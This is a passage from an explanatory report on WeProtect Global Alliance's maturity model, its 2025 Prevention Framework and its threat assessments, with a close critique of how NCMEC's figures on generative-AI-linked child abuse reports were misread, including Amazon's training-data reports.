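The alliance and UNICEF then developed a Maturity Model with four phases for each capability. The alliance's *Preventing and tackling child sexual exploitation and abuse*, which describes the model, is dated June 2023, although the alliance's *Model National Response to end child sexual exploitation & abuse online* gives 2022 as the launch year. In the "building" phase, a capability is limited or ad hoc. In the "enhancement" phase, the country has introduced or improved it, and in the "integration" phase, the country is expanding it within formal systems. At "maturity", the capability works nationwide, meets international standards and has a regular budget.

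For example, a country in the building phase has no connection to INTERPOL's ICSE image database. Thirteen of the 42 countries in the review were in this position. According to the 2016 guidance, a country needs a dedicated police unit and a law that penalises CSAM before it can connect. Once connected, it reaches the enhancement phase, but it may lack the staff or money to use the database well. In the integration phase, police use the database regularly, receive continuing training and have access to international lists of hashes. The country also has a national database where appropriate.

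To reach maturity, a country needs a well-maintained national database with a legal basis, fully trained users, categories that match those used abroad, and the ability to share hashes and images with foreign police. Only 14 of the 42 countries had a national database in 2021, so at most a third could have reached this phase. The four phases are more informative than the review's yes-or-no count, in which a connection to INTERPOL was enough for a "yes".

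To assess itself, a government brings together the bodies responsible for each capability, and they agree on its current phase. They can then decide which gaps to fill first. WeProtect Global Alliance's *The Model National Response Maturity Model*, a short guide to the process, recommends repeating the assessment at least every two years if the government uses it for planning. In Kenya, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, a charity, used an assessment based on the model to find gaps in policing and victim support, and then concentrated on training judicial officers. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Model National Response in practice* describes similar work in Indonesia, Romania and Guatemala, but gives no figures for results in any of the four countries.

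Governments do not have to share their assessments. The alliance asks them to complete a survey about the results, but it keeps individual answers confidential and does not use them to rank countries, in line with the promise Allen described. Officials may be more candid as a result, but outsiders cannot see whether a country has moved from one phase to the next. WeProtect chose confidentiality even though the older EU–US alliance had published its members' self-assessments.

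The Maturity Model also gives the law a larger role than the 2016 guidance did. In the integration phase, companies must report CSAM to the authorities, and in the maturity phase, the law requires them to assess risks and put children's safety first in their design choices. A country that relies on self-regulation can therefore no longer reach the highest phase for industry.

### The Prevention Framework of 2025

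On 11 December 2025, WeProtect Global Alliance launched a Prevention Framework together with its latest threat assessment. It developed the framework with experts, drawing on a survey and workshops, and presented it in a webinar with researchers from Columbia University's CPC Learning Network. Its press release for the launch, *Experts unveil practical plan to end technology-facilitated child sexual abuse crisis* (2025), describes the framework as a practical tool for use across sectors.

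WeProtect Global Alliance's framework, *Preventable, not inevitable*, sets out four areas of action at three levels of prevention. Primary prevention is meant to stop abuse before it starts, secondary prevention to detect and disrupt it, and tertiary prevention to help victims and stop offenders from abusing again. The table gives an example for each combination of area and level.

| Area | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
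|---|---|---|---|
| Child participation and leadership | Design education with children | Design reporting channels with children and survivors | Use survivors' experience to improve services and courts |
| Community education and support | Teach children to keep themselves and others safe | Help people at risk of causing harm | Provide care for child and adult survivors |
| Digital safety | Build safety into products | Use hash matching and detect grooming | Help survivors have images removed |
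| Law, policy and justice | Clarify legal duties and penalties | Require banks to report suspicious payments | Rehabilitate offenders |

The Model National Response groups capabilities mainly by the institutions that provide them, while the Prevention Framework arranges measures by when they take effect. Both cover education, reporting and help for people who might offend. The Prevention Framework, which is newer, has more on children who harm other children, and recommends rehabilitation for them instead of detention or registration. It also calls for regulators with the power and expertise to oversee companies, an approach closer to Britain's Online Safety Act than to the voluntary statements of 2014.

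The Prevention Framework does not mention the Model National Response, so governments have to work out how to combine the two. A year earlier, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Call to Action following the WeProtect 2024 Global Summit* had recommended prevention strategies consistent with the model. The framework also does not mention AI, and it has no phases against which a country could measure itself. It calls for research to test interventions before countries expand them, and for cost-benefit analyses "to strengthen the case for funding prevention". That wording assumes the results will be favourable, but some may not be.

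## How the threat assessments came to cover AI-generated abuse material

WeProtect Global Alliance published the Prevention Framework as part of its fifth Global Threat Assessment, a recurring report on the scale and nature of child sexual exploitation and abuse. Earlier editions came out in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the first does not cover artificial intelligence. In December 2025, the alliance's press release listed a 1,325% rise in reports linked to AI as its first finding, though that figure is difficult to interpret. The positions described here are the alliance's, not personal statements by Shields.

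### How the alliance compiles an assessment

The alliance takes most of the numbers in these reports from NCMEC, the IWF, INTERPOL, Europol and national police forces, and adds case studies from its members. Its *Global Threat Assessment 2019* presents other organisations' figures side by side, so each figure is only as reliable as the original count. The alliance called the report a "meta study", a term that normally suggests pooling data from many studies to calculate a combined estimate, but the report contains no such calculation.

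PA Consulting worked on the first four editions of the threat assessment, according to its *Global Threat Assessment 2023*, and did the 2019 research free of charge. In 2019 the alliance acknowledged that the data and case studies in its first edition had come mostly from North America and Western Europe, and it looked for more evidence from other regions.

The 2021 edition had the most original data. Economist Impact, a research business, asked 5,302 people aged 18 to 20 in 54 countries about their childhoods, and 54% had experienced at least one of four online sexual harms, such as receiving sexually explicit content from an adult. Unlike hotline figures, the survey included people who had never reported anything. But it covered only people who had regular internet access as children, and their childhoods were already over. The alliance and the Tech Coalition also surveyed 32 technology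 companies, of which 87% used hash matching for images and 76% for videos, but only 37% had tools to detect grooming.

The alliance worked with Columbia University on the 2025 assessment, according to ISPCAN's *2025 Global Threat Assessment* (2025). The researchers reviewed academic and other literature published between January 2023 and October 2025, and interviewed 32 people from different sectors and regions in June and July 2025. They surveyed 77 experts in September and drew on four workshops with young people and survivors. A committee of 14 guided the work.

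WeProtect Global Alliance lists the main limits of this method: the researchers read only publications in English, they had little time, and their choice of interviewees and case studies may have introduced bias. A more important limit for AI is that neither the expert survey, which asked which prevention measures should come first, nor the interviews, which gathered opinions, could measure how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The alliance relied on NCMEC for that.

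### From no mention to a new form of abuse

The WeProtect Global Alliance's 2018 threat assessment did not mention AI, deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) or computer-generated imagery. The omission is not surprising, because deepfakes had started to circulate widely only a few months earlier. Its concerns were cheap smartphones, encrypted messaging, live-streamed abuse and hidden websites, one of which had more than 432,000 registered members. For detection, it described hash matching and Project Arachnid, a Canadian system that searches the web for child sexual abuse material.

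AI first appears in the 2019 edition, as a tool for protecting children. WeProtect Global Alliance listed it among "innovative investigative techniques" and wrote that AI and machine learning were doing the "heavy lifting" of finding harmful images and videos at scale. This spared victims some of the repeated circulation of their images and let trained specialists concentrate on the files that most needed their attention. The alliance also noted that systems at the time had trouble recognising the faces, ages and gender of children from different racial backgrounds.

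The only statistic on computer-made images in the 2019 threat assessment is that 2% of the complaints to Ireland's hotline in 2018 concerned "virtual" abuse imagery. The assessment does not explain what "virtual" covered. It also describes INTERPOL's attempt to write a baseline definition of online abuse. INTERPOL kept the definition narrow so that every country could accept it. One proposed criterion was that "the victim is a real child", which would have excluded images of children who did not exist.

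Two years later, the alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2021* defined the production of CSAM more broadly, to include making computer-generated images and manipulating existing material into something new. The alliance warned that many countries had no defined legal position on non-photographic material, and that this gap might matter more as offenders took up computer-generated imagery. It was a good forecast, since image generators became widely available to the public the following year. But the alliance left the point out of its 2022 revision of the Model National Response.

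The 2021 edition also covers detection in more detail. Besides hash matching, the alliance described classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise probable abuse in files that no analyst has seen. It hoped that better facial recognition would help identify victims faster. It wanted governments and companies to agree on a legal basis for such tools, with protection for children's privacy and safeguards against discrimination by AI algorithms.

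By 2023 the alliance was treating generative AI, which creates new text, images, audio or video, as a distinct threat. The summary of WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2023* (2023) names AI-generated imagery and financial sexual extortion as new forms of abuse that made safer product design urgent. In its press release for the report's launch, WeProtect Global Alliance (2023) said that cases of offenders using generative AI had been increasing since early that year.

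According to the same press release, Thorn had examined a sample of the files that offenders shared in their online communities and found that less than 1% were photorealistic computer-generated images, although the volume of these images had grown consistently since August 2022. Thorn sells detection software and stood to gain from concern about new kinds of CSAM, which makes its low estimate more credible. But the estimate covers only the communities that Thorn sampled and is now more than three years old.

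### Harms and remedies in the 2025 edition

In the 2025 edition, WeProtect Global Alliance says offenders use generative AI to create and distribute CSAM at scale, hide their own identities and those of victims, and get around safeguards such as age checks. They also use it to make deepfakes that place real children in sexualised situations. The alliance adds that AI chatbots have quickly become part of the social media, messaging services and everyday tools that children use.

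It also says that generative AI has "fuelled" financial sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to share sexual images of a child unless the child pays. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* is more cautious, raising the concern that extortion gangs may take advantage of the technology. An offender with a fake image would no longer need to trick a child into sending a real one. It is unclear how often this already happens.

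The alliance addresses technology companies in general and has no separate list of recommendations for AI developers. Besides the safety measures in the Prevention Framework, it asks companies to assess effects on children's rights during product development and to publish what they learn about harm to children. It says governments should pass "technology-neutral" laws that cover both existing and future technologies. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence and GenAI*, the alliance also calls for strict regulation, advanced technology and international cooperation, and points out that many generative tools are free and need no technical skill.

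Technology-neutral law is a sensible answer to the gap the alliance had found in 2021. If a law bans an image whatever tool produced it, parliament does not have to amend the law for each new tool. The approach is less helpful to a developer who wants to know what to do differently. For example, the recommendations do not mention checking the data companies use to train their models, which soon became the subject of a public dispute.

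The alliance has also become less hopeful about AI as a protective tool. In 2019 it wrote that AI was playing a "crucial role" in detection, but in 2025 it wrote that AI was rapidly amplifying the risks to children, while efforts to use it to protect them "lag behind".

### The 1,325% increase

The best-known number in the 2025 edition is a 1,325% increase in reports linked to generative AI, based on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC counted 4,700 such reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The percentage is so large partly because the 2023 count was so small. In 2024, AI-related reports made up about one in 300 of the 20.5 million reports to the CyberTipline.

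A report can count as AI-related without containing anything that AI made. The standard reporting form for companies has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, explains in her open *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for different reasons. A company might tick it because it found a generated image, because a user asked a chatbot for illegal material and received none, or because a user uploaded an old photograph to an AI service. All of these warrant a report, but only the generated image is AI-generated CSAM.

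Later descriptions of the figure lost this distinction. In the assessment itself, the alliance accurately described the reports as "linked to generative AI". Its press release changed this to reports linked to "AI-generated child sexual abuse material", and its fact sheet described "an explosion" in such material since 2023 (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2025). In *Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Online Surges Amid Rapid Tech Change*, Columbia University went further and said that the material itself had risen by more than 1,300% in a year. The same claim also spread through a separate study by Childlight, a child safety institute. The Christian Institute, a British campaign group, summarised that study under the headline *AI child abuse content soars over 1,300 per cent across the globe*.

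In the same summary, the alliance warned that trends often reflect "reporting capacity and practices" more than the true scale of harm. Its example was the CyberTipline's total, which fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, largely because companies had begun to bundle related reports and because end-to-end encryption limited detection. The alliance should have attached the same warning to the AI figure.

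### Amazon's reports

In 2025 the alliance published a second figure, showing that NCMEC had received 440,419 reports related to generative AI in the first six months of that year, more than six times as many as in all of 2024. NCMEC had never released CyberTipline figures in the middle of a year before. Coffren (2025) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee on NCMEC's behalf that it did so to alert the public to dramatic increases in several crimes, including the use of generative AI to exploit children.

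In late January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had filed most of these reports, about 380,000. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon explained that it collects public web data to train its AI models, but first scans the data for known CSAM and removes and reports whatever it finds. The scan uses ordinary hash matching, and none of the 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. They were AI-related because Amazon planned to train AI models on the data.

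The reports were also of little use to the police. When Amazon set up this reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable, according to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in an interview published in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). She said the volume raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had, and that the reports contained almost no information to answer them.

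Pfefferkorn had wondered what the half-year number meant ever since The New York Times published it in July 2025, and she wrote to NCMEC on the day of Bloomberg's story. She criticised the statistics, arguing that if companies tick one box for such different things, the total cannot show how much AI-generated CSAM there is. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* took up her argument and blamed both the media and NCMEC for the misunderstanding. It also fairly noted, in Amazon's favour, that finding CSAM in training data is troubling but removing and reporting it is what a company should do.

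Pfefferkorn puts the total for the half-year at 485,000, about 45,000 more than the alliance does, for unclear reasons. Without Amazon's reports, the alliance's total leaves about 60,000 AI-related reports from other companies and the public in six months, and Pfefferkorn's leaves about 105,000. The figure for the whole of 2024 was 67,000, so reports from everyone else were arriving at about two to three times the previous year's rate. That is still fast growth, but far less than the sixfold increase in half the time suggested by the published total.

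The 2024 figure in this comparison may not be sound. Amazon opened its reporting channel that year, so the 67,000 AI-related reports could include some of its hash matches. The Star reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 64,195 reports in 2024, which in theory could account for nearly all of the AI-related reports that year. Amazon's share was probably much smaller, because the 64,195 cover all its businesses and every kind of suspected abuse. But until NCMEC separates Amazon's AI-related reports for 2024 from the rest, the 1,325% increase is uncertain too.

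NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in all of 2025. Amazon says it reported 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM from its training data that year. If each instance was one report, Amazon accounted for almost three-quarters of the total.

The alliance could not have known most of this when it published the assessment, seven weeks before Bloomberg's story. It could have added a note since, but the edition on its website prominently displays the figure of more than 440,000 with no mention of Amazon beside it.

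### Counts of AI-generated files

Better evidence comes from people who have looked at the files. NCMEC's staff labelled about 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The IWF, the British hotline, assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos as child sexual abuse in 2024 and 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The alliance says hotlines received their first reports of such images only by late 2023, so these numbers are large for such new material.

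Both counts probably miss a great deal. In 2021 the alliance reported that about 30 NCMEC analysts were processing 60,000 reports a day, or 2,000 each, which leaves little time to judge how an image was made. As the images become more realistic, analysts are more likely to mistake them for photographs. They can also mistake a photograph for an AI-generated image, but an analyst's label is still much stronger evidence than a ticked box.

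The IWF has found that these images often use the faces or bodies of real children, including children whose abuse is already on record, so they do harm even when the scene shown never took place. It has also found subscription sites that sell such images. In a survey in the 2025 assessment, about one in four teenagers and young adults said they had seen AI-generated sexual images. The question included images of adults, so the figure does not measure exposure to CSAM.

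The main figures differ in what they count:

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 67,000 | Reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI | 2024 |
| 440,419 or 485,000 | Reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI | January to June 2025 |
| 1.5 million | Reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI | 2025 |
| 1,098,047 | Possible CSAM that Amazon found in training data | 2025 |
| 158,000 | Files that NCMEC staff labelled AI-generated | 2023 to 2025 |
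| 15,036 | AI-generated images and videos assessed by the IWF | 2024 and 2025 |

These figures cannot meaningfully be added together, because a single report can contain many files or none, the same image can reach both NCMEC and the IWF, and the periods overlap. NCMEC receives reports that American companies must file by law about users all over the world, while the IWF assesses what the public reports and what its own analysts find. The gap between 158,000 and 15,036 therefore does not mean that the United States has ten times as much of this material as Britain. A trend is meaningful only within one of these series, and only while the organisation behind it keeps searching and labelling in the same way.
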